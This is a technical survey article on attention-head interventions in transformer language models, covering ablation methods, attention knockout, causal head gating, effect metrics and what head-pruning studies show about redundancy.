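# Interventions on attention: head ablation, attention knockout and pattern freezing

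## What does an attention head compute, and where can one intervene?

Attention heads are components of the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. They move information from one position in a text to another, and a large model contains hundreds or thousands of them. To find out what they do, researchers change the attention during a run of the model and compare the result with an unmodified run. They may remove a whole head, block attention between chosen words, or hold fixed how much each head attends to each word while other parts of the computation change. Such experiments can help show which words a head takes information from (routing) and what information it takes (content).

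### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to each vector, so the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus all the updates so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

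There are two kinds of layers. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each token separately and adds the result back to that vector. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes its update at a token from the vectors at that token and the ones before it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to one.

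Attention is therefore the only route between tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on this fact. One of its prompts is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". The prediction comes from the vector at "by", which initially contains no information about Beats Music. MLP layers can transform this vector but can't bring in information from other tokens. If the model answers "Apple" because of the company's name, at least one head must have moved that information to "by", either directly or through the tokens in between.

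### From scores to output

Write xⱼ for the residual stream vector at token j when it reaches the head. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices, Q, K and V, to get a query qⱼ, a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. All three are short, often 64 or 128 numbers. To compute its output at token i, the head first scores every token j:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + mᵢⱼ

The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ is large when the query of token i and the key of token j point the same way. Dividing by the square root of d, the number of entries in each vector, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The last term, mᵢⱼ, is the causal mask. It is 0 when token j is token i itself or an earlier one, and minus infinity when j comes later, so that the model can't use later tokens to predict the next one.

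Softmax turns the scores into weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

A score of minus infinity gives a weight of exactly zero, and all other weights are positive. The weights for each reading token sum to one and share a denominator, so the weight on any one token also depends on the scores of all the others. Together, the weights for all reading tokens make up the attention pattern.

Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights, and a fourth matrix, the output matrix O, converts the sum to the width of the residual stream:

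hᵢ = O (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ)

Programmers usually implement this step by instead joining the results of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplying once by a single large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two procedures are equivalent. Each head in effect adds its own vector to the residual stream, independently of the other heads in the layer, so it makes sense to talk about removing one head and leaving the rest.

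### Routing and content

The four matrices work in two pairs. Q and K appear only in the scores, where all that counts is their combined effect on a pair of tokens. V and O appear only in the output, which one can rewrite as

hᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (O V xⱼ)

Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what the head writes given those tokens. The vector O V xⱼ is the same for every attending token, which affects only how much the vector is scaled.

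This division has observable effects in small models with a single attention layer, where Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Such a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and the information it carries from "keep" favours both "mind" and "bay". It cannot match each preposition to the right noun, so it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

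The separation between routing and content is clean only within a single head. Each head writes its output to the residual stream, and heads in later layers compute their queries and keys from that stream, so the content one head writes can affect where another attends. The best-known example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It can do this because a head in an earlier layer has already added information about the preceding token to each token's vector. If the earlier head had carried different information, the induction head would attend to the wrong position.

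### Three places to intervene

Head ablation replaces hᵢ, the head's output, with zeros, an average or some other value. Attention knockout sets chosen entries mᵢⱼ of the mask to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens, so that token i cannot attend to token j in that head. Pattern freezing replaces all the weights aᵢⱼ with weights recorded in another run but lets the values vⱼ change.

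Knockout also changes the rest of the attention pattern, because softmax redistributes the blocked weight to the remaining tokens. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) includes this redistribution in its formula for estimating knockout's effect. Freezing the pattern is mathematically convenient because it makes the logits a linear function of the tokens in a model without MLP layers.

### A toy head

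To illustrate the differences, suppose a head at the last token of a prompt can attend to three tokens: a start token that opens every text, a subject token that names what the prompt is about, and the last token itself. The table gives invented values for the attention weight on each token and the amount each would add to the logit of the right answer if its weight were 1.

| Token read | Weight (routing) | Effect if read alone (content) | Contribution to the logit |
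|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject token | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Last token itself | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Whole head | 1.0 | | 2.1 |

Without intervention, the head adds 2.1 to the right answer's logit. The same arithmetic works in real models. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show that a logit is a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the starting vector, and that a head's term splits further into one part for each token it attends to. (The split is exact only if one treats layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, as fixed.) These terms include only a head's direct contribution to the logit, not the effects of what later layers do with its output.

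Half the toy head's attention goes to a token that contributes nothing, which is realistic. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token, known as an attention sink, often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. Induction heads, for example, attend mostly to the first token when the text has no earlier occurrence to copy from. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the first token's value as approximately zero, as the toy head does. This is a simplification, because Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) found in *Contribution Weights* that this value tends to point against those of the other tokens, so attending to it can partly cancel their contributions. They also ranked tokens by four measures of importance and deleted the values of the top-ranked tokens. Raw attention weight was the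 worst of the four measures, even when sinks were exempt from deletion.

Attention weights alone do not show what a model uses. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) points out that each contribution is a weight multiplied by a vector, so a large weight on a tiny vector adds little. Even a large contribution does not prove that the answer depends on the head, since later layers may not use it or other heads may supply the same thing. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how such doubts led the field from visualizing attention to intervening on it.

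### Measuring the effect

An intervention changes the model's output, and researchers need a number for the change. Four are common:

- **Probability** is the share that the model gives to the right answer. Many knockout studies, among them that of Geva and colleagues, report its relative change, so that a drop from 50% to 20% counts as a fall of 60%.
- **Logit difference** is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. A difference of 3.5, the average in one experiment described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), means that the model holds the right answer to be about 33 times as probable as the wrong one.
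- **Accuracy** is the fraction of prompts on which the right answer comes out on top.
- **Loss** is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over a text. It needs no chosen answer, which suits tests of general damage, but an average over a whole text can hide the loss of one narrow ability.

Which of two interventions matters more can depend on whether the effect is measured in logits or probabilities, partly because the change in probability depends on the starting point. Heads add to logits, and the step from logits to probabilities is far from linear. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. If a prompt has only two possible answers and the right one leads by 6 logits, an intervention that cuts the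 lead by 3 lowers the right answer's probability from 99.8% to 95.3%, a relative fall of under 5%. If the lead is only 1 logit, an intervention that removes it lowers the probability from 73% to 50%, a relative fall of 32%. The first intervention changes the logits three times as much, but the second causes a relative fall in probability about seven times as large.

The disagreement can arise on a single prompt as well, because a token's probability depends on the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary, while a logit difference depends on only two. Suppose a model gives "Paris" 60%, "Rome" 5% and all other tokens 35%. An intervention that lowers the logits of both cities by 1 leaves their difference unchanged, but the probability of "Paris" drops to about 37%. Another intervention that raises only the logit of "Rome" by 1 reduces the logit difference by 1, but "Paris" keeps about 55%. The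 second intervention is relevant to why the model prefers Paris to Rome, and the first to why it names a city at all.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found such a reversal in GPT-2 XL. They disturbed the subject of factual prompts, restored the original MLP outputs at one token at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. When they disturbed the subject with random noise, the total effect at its last token was 1.74 times that at its middle tokens by probability, but only 0.77 times by logit difference, so which tokens looked more important depended on the measure. They also found that probability can miss heads that work against the right answer. In one test, the probability of that answer was already down to 3%, so a harmful head had almost no room to lower it further. Of two known heads of this kind, they detected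 one using probability and both using logit difference.

For these reasons Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most where measures conflict. But an intervention that only damages the model can lower the logit of a wrong answer and so appear to help the right one, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately. Accuracy is too coarse, because it doesn't change until the right answer stops being the top prediction, and the whole change is then attributed to whichever component caused that last shift.

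Relative measures also depend on the baseline. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports the effect of knockout as a percentage change in log-probability, and warns that readers can compare effect sizes within one panel of its results but not across panels. On that scale, a drop in probability from 90% to 82% is a change of nearly 90%, while a drop from 10% to 9%, which is slightly larger as a fraction of the starting probability, is a change of less than 5%.

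## How is a whole head removed, and what takes its place?

The simplest way to remove a head is to multiply its output by zero. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, do this by giving each head a gate, a number ξ that scales everything the head writes:

hᵢ = ξ · O (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ)

When ξ is 1, the model runs as usual. When ξ is 0, the head adds nothing to the residual stream at any token, and all later layers run on the altered stream. The experimenter runs the same prompts with both settings and compares the results.

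In this formula the gate could come before or after O, because O belongs to a single head. In code that uses one large output matrix for the whole layer, the gate has to come before the multiplication. Afterwards, every entry of the layer's output mixes all the heads, so zeroing a head-sized block of entries removes part of every head's contribution instead of one head's entire contribution.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small. Each prompt was four random words followed by the first three again, and the model had to supply the fourth. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects of the faulty ablation were almost uncorrelated with those of the correct one (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

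### Choosing a stand-in

Zero is only one possible replacement for a head's output. The common choices measure different things:

| Replacement for the head's output | What the experiment measures |
|---|---|
| Zero | The effect of losing everything the head writes |
| Its average over a dataset | The effect of losing whatever varies across that dataset |
| Its output on a random other prompt | The average effect of realistic but wrong information |
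| Its output on a matched prompt | The effect of the detail in which the two prompts differ |
| The constant that gives the lowest loss | The least damage that any replacement unrelated to the prompt can do |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads involved in mathematical reasoning, splits a head's output into its average over many prompts and a deviation that depends on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Suppose the toy head from the previous section adds 2.1 to the right answer's logit on one prompt, but its average output would add only 0.6. Zero ablation then removes 2.1, and mean ablation removes 1.5.

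The difference is largest for a head whose output hardly varies. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that always adds the same large value to the residual stream. Zeroing it could ruin the model's predictions, although the head carries no information about the prompt. In the paper's small model, mean ablation of the first-layer heads doubled the mean squared error, but only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggests that these heads write nearly the same thing for every input.

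Zeroing a head can also cause damage unrelated to the lost information. During training, later layers adapt to a residual stream that includes each head's usual output, and they may never receive one that lacks a head's entire contribution. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing an irrelevant component can therefore disrupt later components that do matter for the task. Consistent with this, a reduced model in its experiments had to keep more components to perform well when zeros replaced the rest. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes an exception for networks trained with randomly skipped layers, since missing outputs were already part of their training.

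The result of mean ablation depends on the dataset used to compute the average. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that the method keeps any information that is constant across that dataset. If every prompt asks for a capital city, a head's average output may still indicate that the answer is a city, and the experiment will then miss the head's role in supplying that information. Averaging over general text instead would reveal that role.

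An average may also be a vector that the head never produces. Resample ablation avoids this by replacing the head's output with its real output from a randomly chosen prompt. It repeats this for many prompts and averages the effects. Suppose the toy head's average of 0.6 comes from prompts on which it adds 0 and equally many on which it adds 1.2. Suppose too that only two answers are possible and the head supplies the right answer's entire lead. The loss on the toy prompt is 0.12 without intervention, 0.69 after zero ablation and 0.44 after mean ablation. Resampling gives 0.69 half the time and 0.26 the other half, an average of 0.48. Mean and resample ablation both remove 1.5 logits on average, but they give different losses because the loss is not linear in the logits.

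One can write the other prompt to match the original except in the detail of interest, such as a name, instead of drawing it at random. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend this. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that suitable pairs are hard or impossible to construct for some tasks. The replacement also depends on the original prompt, so it may contain information that helps the model with the task.

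### Optimal ablation

According to Li and Janson, a replacement can harm a prediction by deleting information about the prompt or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Replacing a head's output on a prompt about France with its output on a prompt about Italy removes evidence for France and also adds evidence for Italy. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model needed the head.

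To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the output with the constant that does the least harm over all the prompts of a task:

a* = argminₐ Eₓ [ L( M(x; a), M(x) ) ]

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction on prompt x, M(x; a) is its prediction when the component's output is fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the average output and improve it by gradient descent.

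If the search finds the best constant, no replacement that ignores the prompt can give a lower loss. Zero and the head's average output are both constants, so neither can do better. Resampling uses a different constant on each draw, and its average loss over those draws can't be lower than the best constant's loss.

They tested the method on GPT-2 small with sentences in which two people go to a shop and one gives something to the other, so the model must name the recipient. For the median component, counting MLP layers as well as heads, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. If they are right that the excess loss is spoofing, most of the damage in a typical zero ablation on this task comes from inserting the zero rather than from removing the head's information.

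Li and Janson acknowledge that the method has limits. If a component normally carries precise information, there may be no neutral constant, and even the best one will give the rest of the model somewhat wrong information. The fitted constants may also let the model solve the task in ways that the intact model did not use. The intact model may therefore have used the head even if the loss is small.

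### How much the choice matters

When the effects are large, different replacements for a head often lead to the same conclusion. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five Llama-3.1-8B heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered performance on GSM8K by 40.6% with zero ablation and by 36.3% with mean ablation. This difference is well within the variation between samples of problems. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated sets of heads and MLP layers in five models on six tasks and found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy drops under the two methods. For heads that continue ordered sequences, *Successor Heads* (2023) found little difference between mean and resample ablation.

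The choice of replacement matters more for ranking individual components. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one they obtained from matched prompts. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

Replacing an output with its average sometimes does more damage than setting it to zero. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. A likely reason is that units in such networks often output zero anyway, so later layers have received that value many times. In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation failed to distinguish heads linked to reasoning from comparison heads. Replacing five heads of either kind lowered a model's score on competition mathematics problems from about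 60 to about 50. The prompts varied so much in length and content that no suitable average was available, and the study instead used zero ablation to test what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely.

### Scoring many heads at once

Ablating heads one at a time takes a separate pass over the data for each head, which means 1,024 passes for Llama-3.1-8B. Michel and colleagues avoid this by calculating how sensitive the loss is to each gate. Write A for the head's output before gating. The loss 𝓛 depends on the gate only through the product ξA, so the chain rule gives

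∂𝓛/∂ξ = A · ∂𝓛/∂(ξA)

In the intact model ξ is 1, and ξA is simply A. Taking the absolute value and averaging over the data gives the head's importance score:

I = E | A · ∂𝓛/∂A |

The dot product sums over all tokens at which the head writes. A single forward and backward pass computes A and its gradient for every head. Taking the absolute value keeps prompts on which the head helps from cancelling those on which it does harm, but the score then no longer shows whether the head is helpful or harmful.

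The score approximates zero ablation by assuming that the loss changes at a constant rate as the gate closes. The approximation can be badly wrong when the model is confident. For the toy head with two possible answers, the gradient predicts that removal raises the loss by 0.23, but the true increase is 0.58. One remedy is to average the gradient over many gate values between 1 and 0, which recovers the true change. Li and Subramani use a related method, among others, to select components. It averages gradients along a path between an original and an altered prompt.

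Both the gradient and one-at-a-time ablation score a head while all the others are intact. With learned gates, a head's importance can depend on which others remain. The experimenter adjusts all the gates together to keep the loss low, while a penalty pushes them towards zero. Kadem and Zheng trace this approach to 2019 work by Elena Voita and colleagues, who used it to find which heads a model didn't need.

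### Causal head gating

A learned gate near 1 is ambiguous. The head may be necessary, or the gate may have stayed open because closing it would make no difference. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, resolve this by fitting the gates under opposite pressures. They leave the model's own weights unchanged and give each head a gate between 0 and 1, placed before the output matrix. They first fit the gates to make the correct text as probable as possible. From that starting point they fit them twice more, once with a slight push towards 1, giving G⁺, and once with a slight push towards 0, giving G⁻. The results sort heads into three roles:

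- **Facilitating** heads keep a high gate even under pressure to close, so their score is G⁻.
- **Interfering** heads keep a low gate even under pressure to open, so their score is 1 − G⁺.
- **Irrelevant** heads go whichever way the pressure pushes them, so their score is G⁺ × (1 − G⁻).

Nam and colleagues tested the method on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions. Starting from the gates in G⁺, they switched heads fully on or off in order of their scores. Removing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the correct text, removing irrelevant heads changed it little, and removing interfering heads raised it until none were left. This test is fairly weak because they had fitted the gates to that same probability and switched each head in much the same setting.

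A comparison with a different method provides stronger support. Nam and colleagues scrambled the examples in a prompt to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then restored the original output of one head at a time to see which heads brought back the right answer. They ran similar tests with prompts about abstract patterns. The heads they identified had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest. To allow for variation between fits, they used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits.

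Over ten fits per task, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering at least once, but few had the same role every time. On syntax questions, at most 1.5% of heads in any model were facilitating in all ten fits, compared with 18% to 38% on mathematics. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Such redundancy also complicates ordinary ablation, because other heads may compensate for the one removed.

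### What removing a whole head leaves unresolved

Ablation replaces a head's weighted sum of values as a whole. The toy head's contribution of 2 from the subject token is a weight of 0.4 times an effect of 5. A head with a weight of 0.8 and an effect of 2.5 would make the same contribution. Removing either has the same direct effect on the logit, so the experiment can't show whether a head matters because of where it attends or because of the information it moves from there. Changing the stand-in doesn't help, because every stand-in replaces the product rather than one of its factors.

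Ablating a head can also change where later heads attend. For example, an induction head may attend to the wrong position because an earlier head's output is missing. The resulting error then combines the loss of the ablated head's content with the change in later attention patterns, unless the experimenter holds those patterns fixed, as *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) does.

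Another difficulty is that one head can do several unrelated jobs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. The head attends from each line break to a previous one. It also attends from the second part of a split word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret", and links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each job, which suggests that the jobs are distinct rather than variants of one operation.

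Luger and colleagues did not ablate this head, but a single gate scales its entire output, so closing the gate would remove all three functions. An experimenter who tested only dates might conclude that the head handles years, and one who tested only line lengths would miss the other two functions. Separating the functions would require a finer intervention. Luger and colleagues propose splitting such a head into several artificial heads that each reproduce one function.

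Testing on a second task can show whether the damage is specific to the first. In Huang's experiment, removing one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word in a copying task by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. These heads clearly mattered for copying, but removing them also impaired arithmetic. The extra damage to copying over arithmetic was not reliably larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger run (p = 0.274).

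## How many heads can a model lose?

Pruning permanently removes parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller and faster. When those parts are attention heads, pruning is also a large ablation experiment. Two such experiments in 2019 suggested that models could work without most of their heads, and later work found something similar in much larger models. How many heads a model can lose depends heavily on how the experimenter chooses them and on the task the pruned model has to perform.

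### Masking heads in a finished model

Michel and colleagues used gates to zero heads in two trained models, changing nothing else. The first model translated English into French, with an encoder to process the English sentence and a decoder to write the French one. Each had six layers of self-attention, in which tokens attend to tokens in the same sentence. The decoder also had six layers of encoder-decoder attention, in which French tokens attend to English ones. With 16 heads per layer, the model had 288 heads. The second model was BERT, an encoder with 144 heads, which they had trained further to judge the logical relation between two sentences.

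They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many of its words and short phrases also appear in a human translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. The intact model scored 36.05.

Removing one head at a time usually made little difference. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, only eight changed the score significantly when removed (p < 0.01), and removing four of those eight raised it. The largest drop was 0.53 BLEU. At p < 0.01, about one head in 96 would pass by chance, so eight may be slightly too many. Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". This conclusion covers only the removal of single heads, because each test left the other 287 in place.

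Michel and colleagues then kept only the best head in a single layer, removing the other 11 in BERT or 15 in the translation model. No layer in BERT showed a significant loss. The same was true of most layers in the translation model, but in the last encoder-decoder layer the score fell by 13.56 BLEU. Choosing the best head on the same sentences used for scoring makes the losses look smaller, so they also chose it on one test set and scored the model on another. Half of the translation model's 18 attention layers then showed a significant loss, and the drop for the last encoder-decoder layer grew to 18.89 BLEU.

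Removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder attention heads ruined the translations, but the model still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of the heads left in either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention. Encoder-decoder attention may be more sensitive to pruning because it is the only route from the English sentence to the French one.

Finally, Michel and colleagues removed heads from the whole model, 10% at a time, starting with those that had the lowest gradient-based importance scores. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and about 40% of BERT's before performance clearly dropped, after which it fell sharply. These limits are far lower than the single-head results might suggest, since 92% of the encoder's heads could be removed one at a time without a significant change. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone worked worse than the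 gradient score. The limit also depended on the task. BERT could lose 50% or 60% of its heads on three other language tasks.

The spare heads seem to emerge during training. In a smaller translation model, pruning after the first or second pass through the training data lowered the score in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, the model kept 85–90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

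### Learning which heads to keep

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, began by describing three kinds of head in a translation model's encoder, based on their attention patterns. A positional head gives its largest weight to the token immediately before or after the current one at least 90% of the time. A syntactic head links grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject, more reliably than a guess based on their usual distance. The third kind, found in the first layer, attends to the rarest words in the sentence. These labels describe where the heads attend but don't identify what information they carry.

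To find out which heads the model needed, they gave each head a learned gate and penalised open gates. Ideally the penalty would be the number of open gates, but that number jumps from one whole value to the next, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Voita and colleagues therefore made each gate random. They drew its value from a smooth distribution stretched slightly beyond 0 and 1, and moved any value outside that range to the nearer end. A gate then has some probability of being exactly 0, and the penalty can use the expected number of open gates:

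𝓛 = 𝓛(translation) + λ Σᵢ (1 − P(gᵢ = 0))

This total changes smoothly with the settings of each gate's distribution. A larger λ closes more gates. By the end of training, nearly every gate was almost always open or almost always closed, so the result was an ordinary model with fewer heads.

Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained English–Russian model with 48 encoder heads and continued to train the encoder along with the gates. They kept the decoder fixed so that it could not compensate for the removed heads. On WMT, a standard translation dataset, ten encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. These losses are small compared with the gain of almost 1 BLEU that, as they note, the original Transformer got from having eight heads per layer instead of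 one.

Pruning removed the positional and syntactic heads last. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had heads for every function Voita and colleagues had identified. With fewer, training changed where the remaining heads attended, so some functions moved to other heads and positional heads also began to track grammatical relations.

### What retraining changes

Pruning without retraining tests whether a finished model depends on a head, while pruning with retraining tests whether a model can learn to do the same task with fewer heads. A head that matters in the finished model may still be replaceable, because the other heads can learn to do what it did. The fact that ten heads were enough on WMT therefore does not show that the other 38 did nothing in the original model.

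In *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021) compared both approaches on BERT and a small translation model. Their own method learns which heads to keep after the number of heads is set. They applied it during training and to an already trained model.

| Pruning method | BERT (144 heads) | Translation model (72 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient score, no retraining | Below 50% accuracy with 24 heads left | About 0 BLEU with 24 heads left |
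| Learned selection, no retraining | Above 70% accuracy with 24 heads left | Above 20 BLEU with 24 heads left |
| Learned selection during training | 5.5% drop in accuracy with 12 heads left | 4.2 BLEU lost with 4 heads left |

The first two methods don't change the model's weights and keep the same number of heads, so they differ only in which heads they keep. Li and colleagues conclude that Michel and colleagues significantly underestimated how many heads a model can lose. Training the weights and the choice of heads together made it possible to prune many more heads.

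A model that can run with few heads may still have benefited from having more during training. Voita and colleagues pruned their WMT model from 144 heads to 26 across all three kinds of attention, and its score fell from 29.6 to 28.90 BLEU. A model with the same 26 heads trained from scratch reached only 28.41.

### Pruning large language models

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023) pruned heads from OPT-66B, a language model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They tested it on 14 tasks, including common-sense and reading-comprehension questions, with zero, one or five worked examples in the prompt. For each task, they ranked the heads by gradient score and removed them 10% at a time, without retraining. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone.

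That figure depends partly on removing different heads for different tasks. When Bansal and colleagues used one ranking averaged over all the tasks, with five examples per prompt, average accuracy fell from 59% with all heads to 57% with 60% of them removed and 53% with 70% removed. The rankings for individual tasks agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.47.

The shared ranking also transferred unevenly to two tasks that were not used to make it. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, the shared ranking did noticeably worse than one made for that task. On MathQA, a set of five-option mathematics questions, it did about as well as a task-specific ranking, but the model scored only 20–26%. Guessing would score 20%, so the model had little accuracy to lose.

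Bansal and colleagues suggest that large models may be undertrained, which would explain why so many heads were unimportant. If so, newer models should have fewer heads to spare, because developers train them on far more text for their size. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. On average, about 12% of heads could be zeroed while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. The share of heads ranged from about 6% to 21% across models.

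This is much less than 70%, but it doesn't settle whether newer models have fewer spare heads, because the two studies chose heads differently. Bansal and colleagues removed the heads that mattered least to each task. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed inactive heads, mostly ones with unusually small outputs, and chose them separately for each prompt. Their method would usually keep a head that writes a large vector, even if that vector is irrelevant to the question. They also aimed to remove at most 30% of heads, so their 12% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many heads the models could lose.

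Their results also show that attention weights alone are a poor way to identify inactive heads. When they zeroed the heads that attended most to the first token, they could remove fewer than 5% of heads on average before accuracy fell by more than 1%. A head's output is a better indicator because it reflects both routing and content.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless recommends using attention to the first token to guide pruning. It describes heads that mostly attend there as dumping grounds for surplus attention, and argues that higher layers tolerate pruning so well because these heads are concentrated in them. The disagreement may be partly due to the choice of models. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that first-token attention was the best measure for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-14B, but did badly throughout the OLMo 2 family.

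The unit of removal has changed too. In many current models, each head has its own queries, but several heads share one set of keys and values. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes the shared keys and values together with all the query heads that use them. It chooses which groups to remove by their effect on perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the average loss) and recalculates that effect as pruning proceeds. A pruning percentage for such a model may count groups rather than individual heads, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures from 2019.

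### When removing a head improves the answers

Removing any one of four of the eight significant heads in Michel and colleagues' encoder improved translations. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) report similar effects in mathematics in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*. They removed one head at a time from four layers of three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3-8B, and tested each version on the 500 problems in MATH500. As in the 2019 study, removing a single head often did no harm, but in three of the models, removing one particular head in the first layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

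Some of the large apparent gains from removing a head may be due to chance. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 16 percentage points higher on counting and probability without one of its heads, but MATH500 has only 38 problems in that category, so the gain is six more correct answers. That head was also singled out from 48 after the test. Even if no head were harmful, removing heads would change some answers more or less at random, and the best of 48 results would probably look like an improvement.

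Nguyen and colleagues also give full, mixed results for another layer of this model. Removing a single head improved the geometry score for 11 of the layer's 12 heads, but lowered the number theory score for eight. One of these removals raised the counting and probability score from 63% to 82% and lowered the precalculus score from 66% to 59%. This looks more like a change in which problems the model solves than a general improvement.

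Nguyen and colleagues offer more convincing evidence because they used training questions to learn which head to remove for a given problem, then tested the method on new ones. It solved more problems than ordinary random sampling. But they counted a problem as solved if any of N answers was right, so when N is above one, the method can do better just by producing more varied answers, even if the removed heads were not harmful.

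Few heads seem to do harm in every context. Nam and colleagues ran ten fits for each task and model, and at most 1.3% of heads interfered in all ten, although many more interfered in at least one.

### Does a removable head do nothing?

A head can contribute to an answer and still be removable. Suppose two heads each add 2 logits to the right answer's lead, while the rest of the model favours a wrong answer by 1, so the right answer leads by 3. If we remove either head, it still leads by 1 and accuracy doesn't change. Both heads would therefore look removable if we ablated them one at a time and measured only accuracy. But if we remove both, the wrong answer wins by 1.

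In this example the logit difference would reveal both contributions, but it can still fail if later components compensate for the missing head. Testing heads together helps, but there are too many combinations to try them all. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) criticises early pruning methods for scoring heads in isolation, with no way to account for overlap between them.

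Another possibility is that the head matters for something the test leaves out. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, provide the clearest example. They kept GPT-2 XL's weights fixed and learned which of its 1,200 heads they could switch off without raising its loss on Wikipedia text. Removing the 729 heads they found lowered perplexity on other Wikipedia text from 10.08 to 9.16, while removing 729 random heads raised it to 147.

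But when given 16 tokens from its training data, the intact model could recite exactly the next 16 for 5,590 passages, which fell to 315 after pruning. Pruning likewise improved perplexity and greatly reduced recitation in two Pythia models.

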